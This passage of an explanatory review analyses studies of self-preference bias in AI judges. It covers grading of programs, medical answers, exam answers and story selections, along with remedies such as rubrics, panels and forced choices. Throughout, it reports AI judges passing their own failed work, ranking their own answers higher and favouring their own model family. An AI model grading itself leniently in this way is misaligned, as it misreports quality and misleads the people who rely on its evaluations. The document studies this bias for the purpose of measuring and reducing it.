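Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped programs by how accurately the twelve judges had graded them, and recalculated the ratios within each group. If difficulty alone explained the ratios, they should have dropped to about 1. GPT-5's dropped to between 7 and 15 on programs graded with 50% to 80% accuracy, and to zero on those graded with 80% to 90% accuracy, where it caught all of its own failures. Claude Sonnet's stayed between 1.3 and 2.8. GPT-oss-120B's ranged from 1.1 on the hardest of these groups to 7.4 on the easiest, with a very wide interval, so little can be concluded from it.

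Another control used only tests that GPT-5 and one other capable model had both failed. GPT-5 passed its own program 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet's, 7.1 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's, and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 235B's. Each comparison used 209 to 247 tests. Weaker models, whose errors are more obvious, therefore inflate the ratio of 20, but a large gap remains when GPT-5 is compared with capable models on the same tests.

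Even this doesn't show that GPT-5 passes its programs because they are its own, since it may misread a problem the same way when it writes and when it grades. GPT-oss-120B passed about 30% of GPT-5's failures and only 20% of its own, which self-preference can't explain. The two OpenAI models may misread problems in similar ways, or GPT-5's errors may be hard to see. Comparing programs that print the same wrong output would help to separate these explanations.

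### Length, familiarity and recognition

Long programs are also harder to check. Among each judge's own LiveCodeBench programs, the combined ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter and 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval it showed no trend with length.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* summarises earlier studies that offered two explanations more to do with authorship. One is that judges recognise their own text. The other is familiarity. A judge may like any text that it finds predictable, and its own text is usually the most predictable. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model expects the words it reads.

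If familiarity fully explained the bias, a judge would be as lenient with other models' outputs as with its own when their perplexity was similarly low. Pombal and colleagues could test this on the nine open models. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity therefore doesn't account for all of the bias on LiveCodeBench, though it might account for the small bias on the other two benchmarks. The higher-perplexity quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for a reliable comparison.

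For recognition, the researchers asked each of the nine judges whether it had written a given output, and then split its own outputs by its reply:

| Benchmark | Ratio when the judge recognised its output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On LiveCodeBench, judges were lenient with the programs they recognised as their own and harsher than usual with the ones they didn't. On IFEval the difference is small enough to be chance. Recognition may cause the leniency on LiveCodeBench, but a judge that thinks a program is correct may be more inclined to say that it wrote it. The programs that judges recognised may also have been longer or have had subtler errors. To test whether recognition causes leniency, an experiment would have to change whether the judge recognises a program without changing the program.

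### Medical answers: two measures that disagree

Measured by the ratio, judges showed less favouritism on HealthBench than on programming tests, even though HealthBench criteria often call for judgment. Six judges had ratios clearly above 1, with GPT-5 highest at 1.54. Four were clearly below 1, including both Llama models, and two were not clearly on either side of 1.

The researchers also calculated how many points each judge added to each model's score. They subtracted the reference panel's score from the judge's, then subtracted the judge's average difference from the panel across all twelve models to allow for general leniency or strictness. By this measure, too, six judges favoured themselves, four marked themselves down and two did neither, but they weren't the same judges.

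| Judge | Ratio | Points added to its own score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 12B | 1.03 | −2.1 |

Only Gemma 4B and GPT-5 clearly favoured themselves on both measures. One reason the measures disagree is that leniency helps weak models more. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of every model's failed criteria adds 15 points to the score of a model that fails half the criteria, but only 7.5 points if the model fails a quarter. Subtracting the judge's average doesn't correct this, so the judge seems to favour the weaker model. For example, Llama 4 Scout failed about half the criteria, and five judges from other families added more to its score than it did itself.

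That can't explain the two clear cases. No other judge added more than 4.9 points to Gemma 4B's score, or more than 1.9 to GPT-5's. Gemma 4B also added 8.5 points to the score of Gemma 12B and 5.8 to that of Gemma 27B, both larger models in its family, and subtracted 12.5 from GPT-5's. The panel scored GPT-5 higher than Gemma 4B by 23.5 points, but with Gemma 4B as the only judge, their scores would have been almost equal.

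GPT-5's 4.6-point bonus would not have changed the ranking here, since the panel already put it 8 points ahead of the next model, but it could easily change the order of closely matched models. Undeserved passes explain little of the bonus. GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of the criteria its own answers failed, compared with 5.4% for unrelated models. Its answers failed only about a quarter of the criteria, so the excess adds less than one point by simple count. Most of the bonus probably comes from undeserved fails, which the ratio doesn't measure. GPT-5 often rejected what the panel accepted, but it seems to have done this less to its own answers.

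Some of those rejections may also have been right. A demanding judge may notice omissions that the panel missed, and its own answers may have fewer of them. The panel's members are imperfect graders themselves. On HealthBench's test for graders, the four with a reported result scored between 0.61 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect. But the panel can also make bias look smaller. When the researchers rebuilt it without its OpenAI member, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

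Several of the smaller biases did not hold when the researchers compared each judge only with models of similar quality, defined as those in the same third of the HealthBench ranking. Qwen 235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95, and Claude Haiku's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. GPT-5's ratio was still 1.38, and Gemma 4B's rose to 1.35.

### Which medical criteria attract favouritism

Pombal and colleagues used a regression on about 212,000 verdicts to look for kinds of criteria on which judges are especially lenient with themselves, and found that negative criteria were one. A judge grading itself is slightly more likely to overlook a fault than its general leniency would predict, with odds 8% higher than for a positive criterion (interval 1% to 16%). In the fever example, the judge would be slightly more likely to excuse its own "He'll be fine in a day or two".

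Topic seemed to matter more. A model's extra odds of being too lenient towards its own output were about double for emergency referrals and for global health, and 6.5 times for communication. The last figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.1 to 38.

The researchers conclude that subjective topics are particularly vulnerable to self-preference, but their regression only partly supports this. The regression also included the quality each criterion measures, such as accuracy, completeness or communication quality. Communication quality is among the most subjective things a medical criterion can measure, yet judges were no more lenient with themselves on it than on accuracy. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, showed no clear difference from accuracy either. Favouritism therefore appears to vary by topic, but the regression does not show that subjectivity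 is the reason.

### More reasoning made judges more accurate, not fairer

More reasoning did not clearly reduce self-preference in either judge. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort, 1.48 with medium and 1.60 with high, none distinguishable from 1. Claude Sonnet's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at every higher level, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

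This appears to contradict Chen, Wei and colleagues, who found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. But they measured how often a judge picks its own wrong answer, while the ratio divides a judge's rate of errors in its own favour by its rate of errors in favour of other models. If reasoning cut a judge's undeserved passes from 40% to 20% for its own outputs and from 40% to 12.5% for others, the judge would make half as many mistakes in its own favour, but its ratio would rise from 1 to 1.6. Pombal and colleagues report only ratios for this experiment, so both findings may be true.

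### What a panel of five removed

The last remedy in the study was a majority vote of five judges from different families: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemma 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 235B. For each member's outputs, the researchers compared the panel's ratio with that member's own.

| Whose outputs | LiveCodeBench, own verdict | LiveCodeBench, panel | IFEval, own verdict | IFEval, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
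| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On LiveCodeBench, the panel significantly reduced the ratio for every member except Qwen 235B. On IFEval, where there was little bias to remove, no individual change was significant.

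Pombal and colleagues take the remaining 4.18 as a sign that panels reduce self-preference without eliminating it. It could equally be a sign that GPT-5's failures are hard to catch. GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so at least two other judges must have accepted a failed program before the panel did. The panel's ratio of 0.41 for Gemma 27B probably reflects failures that are easy to catch, not a bias by Gemma against its own outputs, since Gemma's own ratio was about 1. If most of the 4.18 comes from the difficulty of catching GPT-5's failures, the panel reduced self-preference more than that figure suggests. Testing a panel without GPT-5 would show how much of the 4.18 is due to GPT-5's own vote.

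The study gives less guidance on which judges to put on a panel. The researchers say that panels help mainly because their members are accurate, and to a lesser extent because the members come from different model families, but the regression they cite doesn't support this. It covers all 2,497 possible panels of two to six of the twelve judges, but it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the result of their combined vote. It also links higher accuracy to higher ratios. Ten more percentage points of average accuracy go with an average ratio that is 0.23 higher on IFEval and 1.76 higher on LiveCodeBench, as one would expect when the most accurate judge, GPT-5, also has the highest ratio. To learn which panels work, the researchers would need to calculate each panel's majority verdict, which they could do with the verdicts they already have.

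## Experiments that add, remove or restructure the rubric

Pombal and colleagues gave judges the same criteria in every format. Three other experiments from 2026 changed or removed the grading instructions, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Ansari and colleagues removed a medical rubric, found about as much self-preference without it, and concluded that rubric design is not an effective tool against self-preference. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had AI judges grade exam answers against official standards and found no family preference. Yang and colleagues asked judges to make five narrow choices instead of one broad one, and report that this cut bias by 31.5% on average.

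### Medical answers ranked with and without a rubric

Ansari and colleagues took 620 questions about patient care that practising American physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering platform. Eight models answered every question, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series. Each model then judged all eight answers to a question at once, in random order and without model names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on the five scales described earlier, which include accuracy and completeness, and ranked the answers from best to worst.

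On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The average places in the table are calculated from the published win rates and rank differences.

| Judge | Place it gave its own answer | Place the others gave that answer | Difference in places | Difference in score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
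| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers slightly below the middle of the field, while Sol ranked them close to the top. The difference is much smaller for Claude Opus 5, but it could hardly have been larger, because the other judges already placed its answers second on average, which left only about one place to gain.

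For 100 randomly chosen questions, the researchers asked the same judges to rank the same answers on overall quality, with no criteria. The average difference was 1.26 places (1.16 to 1.36). Going by the two intervals, the rubric probably removed at most about 0.15 places, or an eighth of the favouritism, and may have removed none.

The researchers ran this test to check whether the rubric was causing the self-preference, for instance by rewarding a style that some judges share. The rubric clearly wasn't the cause. This design is poorly suited to testing whether a rubric could reduce self-preference.

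### The rankings did not have to follow the rubric

The result came from the judge's overall ranking both with and without the rubric. The instructions told judges to rank by overall clinical judgment and allowed the ranking to differ from the score totals. A judge could therefore give its own answer 21 points out of 25 and a rival 22, yet still rank its own answer first, even though the rival would win under analytic grading. The experiment thus compared two holistic rankings, one made alongside five sets of scores.

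The rubric also made little difference to the rankings overall, so it could not have done much about the favouritism in them. Each judge's rankings with and without the rubric agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time, and on the best answer 87.1% of the time. Each set of eight answers forms 28 pairs, so about 2.4 pairs changed order on average. Some of those changes may be noise, since the judges ranked each set only once per condition.

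The scales were also broad. For clinical utility, the judge rates how useful the response is for providing high-quality care, which leaves it almost as much freedom as having no scale. If clearer criteria help by leaving fewer verdicts in doubt, as the theory predicts, these scales were unlikely to help. The judges also compared eight answers side by side, and Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in direct comparisons than in checklist grading.

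The scores may have been fairer than the rankings. The undeserved bonus averaged only 0.17 points on the five-point scale across the eight judges, and two judges marked themselves down. But these raw differences also reflect how strict each judge is. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers about 3.7 on average, while the other judges gave them about 4.4, yet it ranked its own answers above 94% of the competing ones. If Terra gave its rivals even lower scores, adding up the scores would preserve its favouritism. If it instead ranked its answers higher than its own scores justified, adding up the scores would remove some of that favouritism. The published averages don't show which happened.

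GPT-5.6 Sol's bonus of 0.32 per scale adds 1.6 points to its total, which is more than the difference between any two of the five models whose average totals were between 20.4 and 21.7 out of 25.

A second experiment suggests that some favouritism enters the scores. The same models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient, and then judged the conversations. Judges ranked their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than other judges did, depending on how much of the conversation they saw. When the researchers put every judge's scores on a common scale to adjust for strictness, judges still scored their own conversations 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations higher. Adding up the scores with a fixed formula would not have removed this part of the favouritism. The researchers could check this directly for the 620 medical questions by ranking the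 answers by their score totals, which they already have.

### Names, relatives and the missing physicians

Ansari and colleagues also tested whether hiding models' names reduces self-preference. For 200 questions, they labelled each answer with the model that wrote it. The judges' average preference for their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced it. After correction for testing eight judges, only Claude Opus 5's reduction was statistically significant.

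Judges also favoured answers from the other model in their family. Together, the two judges in a family ranked the family's two answers 1.27 places higher than unrelated judges did. Half of those rankings concern a judge's own answer, so the researchers caution that the figure doesn't separate family preference from self-preference. If the average weights every combination of judge and answer equally, the figures roughly imply that judges ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher than unrelated judges did, and the other family model's answers about 1.2 places higher. That would make family preference nearly as strong as self-preference. The main self-preference figure of 1.22 is lower than 1.4 because it counts the other family model among the outside judges.

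Blinded physicians were still reviewing the answers when the researchers published, so the only outside standard is other AI judges. If GPT-5.6 Sol detects medical errors that the other judges miss, its answers may deserve a higher place than 4.7. The finished review should show how much of the 1.22-place difference was justified. The review matters less for measuring the rubric's effect, because the judges ranked the same answers with and without the rubric.

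### Exam answers graded against an official standard

Lin's questions came from three Taiwanese national examinations and covered eight subjects, including mathematics, civics, chemistry and Chinese. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, each answered 24 questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times. They used the official reference answer where the examining board had published one, and criteria with defined score levels where the source had them.

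Lin reports the average share of full marks for each combination of judge and writer:

| Judge | GPT-5.6 Luna's answers | Claude Sonnet 5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Luna is the more lenient judge, and both judges gave Sonnet's answers slightly higher marks. A double difference removes both effects. It takes each judge's average for its own family minus its average for the other family, and adds the two results:

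(0.874 − 0.886) + (0.864 − 0.861) = −0.012 + 0.003 = −0.009

If Sonnet's answers are better, that lowers Luna's difference and raises Sonnet's by the same amount, so quality cancels out. Strictness cancels because each difference uses only one judge's marks. The total of −0.009 means judges marked their own family down by 0.0045 on average, less than half a point out of 100. Lin writes that each family slightly favored the other, but by these averages Sonnet scored its own answers 0.003 higher.

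This is good evidence against a large family preference in these exams, but weaker evidence against a small one. Lin gives no confidence interval for the comparison. If one judge had given its own family's answers an extra 0.2 on a single question, the double difference would have moved by 0.2 ÷ 24, or about 0.008, which is nearly as large as the reported result. With only one model per family, the comparison also can't separate family preference from self-preference.

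The exam left little room for favouritism. Six of the 24 questions had a single criterion with two levels, so judges could hardly disagree, and 16 had an official answer. The other eight were mostly essays, where a preference for a familiar style would be most likely to appear, but Lin reports only averages over all the questions.

### Taking away the criteria, then the official answer

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for the twelve questions with the most detailed rubrics. The same judges regraded the same answers, once with the official answer but no criteria and once with neither. Lin compared the conditions using the intraclass correlation coefficient, which measures reliability and is 1 when the judges are interchangeable and 0 when the score depends only on which judge graded.

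| What the judge received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria did not measurably change reliability and raised scores by only 1.6 points out of 100. Removing the official answer as well inflated scores by 7.4 points. Judges also benefited from more reasoning effort without the official answer, whereas it had made almost no difference to their scores when they had the answer.

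Without the official answer, the judges' scores still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could work out themselves. On questions they could only check against the official answer, the spread between the writers' scores fell to about a third of its earlier size. This suggests that a judge that has no official answer and can't work one out tends to give every writer a good mark.

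A fall in reliability doesn't necessarily mean that judges disagree more. Roughly,

reliability = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance from judges' disagreement)

Suppose judges' scores for the same answer vary by 0.05. If the answers themselves vary by 0.22, reliability is 0.95, but if they vary by only 0.043, it is 0.43. Lin found this pattern in the original study's six questions with no published criteria. The judges disagreed no more than usual, but reliability was only 0.466 because they gave all the answers similar marks.

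The claim that criteria are redundant rests on comparing official answers with and without criteria, which was possible for only nine of the twelve questions, most of them calling for short, checkable answers. According to Lin's list of questions, the examining boards published no official answer for the other three, all writing tasks, so removing the criteria left the judges with no guidance. These three contributed little to the comparison in any case, since the six writers' marks on them stayed within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance the judges had.

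Lin reports no family comparison for the stripped conditions, so we can't tell whether the rubric reduced self-preference. Luna and Sonnet may not have favoured their own families even without a rubric, in which case there was no bias for it to remove. The lower reliability doesn't settle this, because judges can disagree about an answer without either favouring its author. Lin has published the grading reports, so anyone could calculate the same double difference for each condition. If it rose from −0.009 to, say, 0.05 when the official answer was removed, that would be direct evidence that the official answer had been reducing favouritism.

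### When a reference answer helps

Other research supports the idea that reference answers make AI judges more accurate. *Testing the Testers* (2025), which summarises earlier work on AI judging, reports that reference answers cut judges' failure rate from 70% to 15%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges rating one response at a time without a reference gave mostly high ratings, since most responses look good in isolation. When these judges rated the same response ten times, even the most stable gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

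A reference answer should also reduce the self-preference that arises when a judge repeats its own mistake, because the judge only has to compare two results instead of redoing the calculation. The fever question is harder to grade against a reference, because a good reply can differ from a paediatrician's in wording, order and even choice of medicine. The judge must still decide which differences matter, and may favour its own answers when it does.

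Criteria may matter more for questions like that. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) removed criteria and reference answers separately, and each time the AI judges' scores matched human scores less well. The drop was larger without the criteria, the opposite of what Lin's result would suggest. Yet the judges' consistency hardly changed. Lin had no human grades and compared the conditions mainly by how well the judges agreed, so Lin's experiment could have missed a similar drop in agreement with humans.

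In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, AI judges matched people best with a shorter rubric that described the lowest and highest scores but not the levels in between.

Essays, which usually have no reference answer, give some further support for specific criteria. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), Llama 4 graded student essays with their original detailed rubrics and then with a generic one. With the generic rubric, agreement with the human grades fell from 0.638 to 0.561 on one set of essays (1 is perfect agreement). Removing the three graded examples from the prompt lowered agreement more on another set, from 0.663 to 0.503. Graded examples may help a model grade essays in some of the ways an official answer helps it grade mathematics questions.

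None of these four studies measured self-preference. They provide evidence that reference answers and specific criteria make judges more accurate, which should help to reduce favouritism if judges favour themselves when they are unsure. But GPT-5's programming verdicts showed that a judge can be very accurate overall and still favour itself.

### Five forced choices instead of one

Yang and colleagues compared favouritism under two sets of instructions. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests from AlpacaEval, such as explaining quantum computing or writing a poem. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, with the pair shown in both orders. The bias score is how often a model chose its own answer in both orders,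 minus how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest preference for itself. It chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 0.307. Eight models clearly favoured themselves and nine clearly disfavoured themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative bias, at −0.229. The average bias over all twenty models was only about 0.02, because strong biases in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

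These figures depend on which answers the two scoring models rated as equal in quality. If they overrate Claude's answers, Claude will seem to disfavour itself when it correctly prefers a rival's answer. The researchers meant to exclude models related to the scorers, but they included two of Google's Gemma models while using Google's Gemini as a scorer. If Gemini overrated Gemma's answers, the study would understate Gemma's preference for itself.

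To try to reduce the bias, the researchers asked four of the most biased models to judge which answer was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before making a final choice. In a separate prompt, they asked the judge to explain its reasoning first.

| Judge | Bias with a single choice | Bias with an explanation first | Bias with five choices | Reduction with five choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
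| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.307 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.206 | 8.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.181 | 0.155 | 0.133 | 26.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.152 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 21.1% |

The average reduction is 31.5% across all four models, but 18.8% without LongCat. DeepSeek's bias fell by only 0.020, about the typical standard error for a single estimate, although using the same pairs under both prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise. For Gemma 3 27B, asking for an explanation reduced bias almost as much as asking for five choices.

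Yang and colleagues describe the baseline that the five choices replaced as direct scoring, in which the judge rates each answer separately on five scales. But the baseline figures are identical to those from the main experiment, where the judge saw two answers and had to reply with a single letter, A or B. So the reduction almost certainly comes from changing one pairwise prompt into another. This gives no reason to think forced choices are fairer than direct scoring.

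The new prompt was also less structured than the description of the method suggests. In the description, the majority of the five choices decides the winner, but the published prompt tells the judge to decide on overall quality and output only one letter. A judge following that prompt never writes down its five choices, and no fixed rule combines them. The prompt also says that the structured approach reduces cognitive bias, and that reminder may account for some of the improvement.

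A less consistent judge can also look less biased on this measure. If LongCat started reversing itself when the answers changed places, and lost half of its firm choices for both its own answers and others', its bias would fall from 0.307 to about 0.154 without its becoming any fairer. Llama 3.2 3B, an extreme case, had a bias of −0.001 but chose the same answer in both orders for only about 1.4% of the pairs that did not include its own answer. The researchers report that judges could still identify clearly better answers under the new prompt, which makes a large loss of consistency less likely. Publishing how often the judges reversed themselves under each prompt would show whether they became less consistent.

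### Why the conclusions differ

The three experiments gave judges different kinds of help. Ansari and colleagues named five broad qualities and let the judge rank freely. Lin supplied official answers for most questions and had the judge mark each criterion at a fixed level. Yang and colleagues had the judge consider five qualities in turn, but gave it no information about what a correct answer contains. It may well be that broad scales do nothing, that an official answer leaves little room for favouritism, and that a more detailed prompt helps some judges.

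The studies also used different tasks. A model's answer to a clinical question has a style, order and emphasis that the same model might favor when grading, and a short answer in a physics exam has much less room for these. Lin's result might therefore have been the same without any rubric, and Ansari and colleagues might have found less self-preference with the same broad scales if their questions had been easier to check.

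A better experiment would use one set of answers covering both medical advice and exam questions. Judges would grade each answer on its own, with and without a reference answer and with and without a specific checklist. All checklist scores would be calculated with a fixed sum, and human experts would grade the same answers. Comparing the double difference across the four conditions would show how each part of the rubric affects favouritism.

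| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Favouritism measured under each condition? | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues, rubric removed | Five broad scales, present or absent | Yes: 1.22 and 1.26 places | Whether broad scales make an overall ranking fairer |
| Ansari and colleagues, names revealed | Model names, hidden or visible | Yes: 1.24 and 1.15 places | Whether hiding names protects against self-preference |
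| Lin, family comparison | Judge and writer, with the full rubric throughout | Only with the full rubric | Whether two families favour themselves when judges have official standards |
| Lin, parts removed | Criteria, then the official answer as well | No | Which part of the rubric keeps judges' scores reliable |
| Yang and colleagues | One overall choice, or a prompt listing five choices | Yes, in four highly biased judges | Whether a more detailed prompt makes pairwise comparison fairer |

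## How favouritism gets past written criteria

Written criteria narrow what a judge has to decide, but favouritism can still enter at three points. The judge may recognise the answer it is grading, it may interpret the criteria in its own way, and often a model wrote the criteria. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. For example, hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't help if the criteria omit the same things as the answer.

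### Recognising one's own text

One early explanation was that judges recognise their own writing and favour it. In 2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles to identify their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%. Across the trained versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

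The recognition training may have changed the model's preferences directly, so the result doesn't prove that recognising its own summaries makes a model favour them. In both tests, the model saw a pair of summaries and picked one. A model that learns to pick its own summary when asked who wrote it might do the same when asked which is better. The researchers also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, and these fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference. So recognition training is not the only thing that moves the two measures together. Something more general, such as how decisive a model has become, could affect both.

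The researchers also told the judges who had written each summary, then swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. On the other collection, and for Llama 2 on both, the swap made no clear difference.

Judges found it much harder to recognise their own summaries when they saw only one at a time. In that setting, only GPT-4 had any real ability to identify its own work, and it usually denied having written the summary it was shown. A checklist that shows the judge one answer at a time should therefore reduce favouritism that depends on recognition, though Pombal and colleagues found that newer judges were lenient towards programs they recognised as their own, even when they saw each program alone.

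### Believing that a text is one's own

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removes writing style from the experiment. Ten models each made thirty selections of 20 items from a pool of 200 one-sentence story ideas. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence, each with a written description of its lowest and highest scores. Each idea was worded the same whichever model chose it, but the choices differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

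Without labels, some judges scored their own selections much higher than the rest, by 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. But nearly every judge scored Kimi's selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that used two neighbouring scores for almost all their ratings. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

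Self-preference can average near zero even when individual judges have strong preferences in opposite directions, as it did among the twenty models that Yang and colleagues tested. When the researchers let self-preference vary by judge, its standard deviation was between 0.41 and 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections by half a point while others penalise theirs. But ordinary differences in taste between any judge and any author could produce a similar spread, so this doesn't establish that any particular judge prefers its own selections.

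The second experiment added labels. The researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one from another model, and presented each of them once as "your own selection" and once as the work of another language model. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the first label, and who had really chosen it made no measurable difference. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own, though in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 scored those selections higher than it had without labels, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for selections labelled as another model's. The shift appeared on all four criteria, so describing the ends of each scale did not prevent it.

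The researchers repeated the test on 90 research proposals, which they had rewritten in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24 on ten-point scales, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

A judge's belief about who wrote an answer can therefore change its score on a written criterion. The unlabelled results give little sign that judges here formed that belief without being told. The effect matters most in systems that tell a model it is reviewing its own draft. It seems to conflict with the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, where showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. This may be because a model doesn't always connect a product name with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. The experiments also differ in format, since the medical judges ranked eight answers side by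 side.

### Favouring predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed the familiarity explanation, that judges favour their own answers because they find them predictable. They compared eight judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. GPT-4 had the largest measured bias. It agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes for a rival's, a difference of 52 percentage points.

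Much of that difference could come from errors in the votes. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is really better in 90% of pairs, and that people vote for the wrong answer 10% of the time. Then 9% of all pairs are mistaken votes for the rival and another 9% are correct votes for it. A perfect judge, which favours neither model, would agree with only half of the votes for the rival but 99% of the votes for GPT-4, so its measured bias would be 0.49.

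The test of predictability doesn't depend on that number. For six open models, the researchers used perplexity to measure how predictable each answer was to the judge, then sorted the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and about as strongly when another model had written it. Newer Llama models showed the same pattern. But the researchers couldn't get perplexities from GPT-4, so they couldn't test the explanation on the judge with the largest bias.

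Later results suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. When Chen, Wang and colleagues rewrote competing answers in one style, the gap between judges and their reference panel shrank. On programming tests, however, Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference among the programs that judges found most predictable. The story experiment also suggests that something besides predictability is involved, though its evidence is weaker than its researchers suggest. They argue that a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it, yet judges did not favour them on average. But every selection used sentences from the same pool, so a judge had no particular reason to find its own selection's wording more predictable. The experiment therefore tests whether judges favour familiar choices of ideas. Its label effect is stronger evidence, since predictability can't explain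 why an identical text gets two different scores.

When a judge grades with a checklist, wording that is predictable to it could affect the grade wherever an answer leaves something unsaid. Suppose the fever reply had ended with "Keep a close eye on him." A judge that tends to use this phrase before a list of danger signs might accept it as a warning, while another judge would reject it because the reply names no signs. Requiring the reply to name at least two signs would make this difference less likely.

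### Favour that spreads through training data

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large model favours small models trained on its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies, or students, in pairwise comparisons.

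To calculate the preference leakage score, take the amount by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, and express it as a percentage of that average. The score is the mean of this percentage across both students. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge's student 40%, each student averages 50%, so the score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50, or 20%. The table gives the average score over two benchmarks.

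| The two large models, as teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

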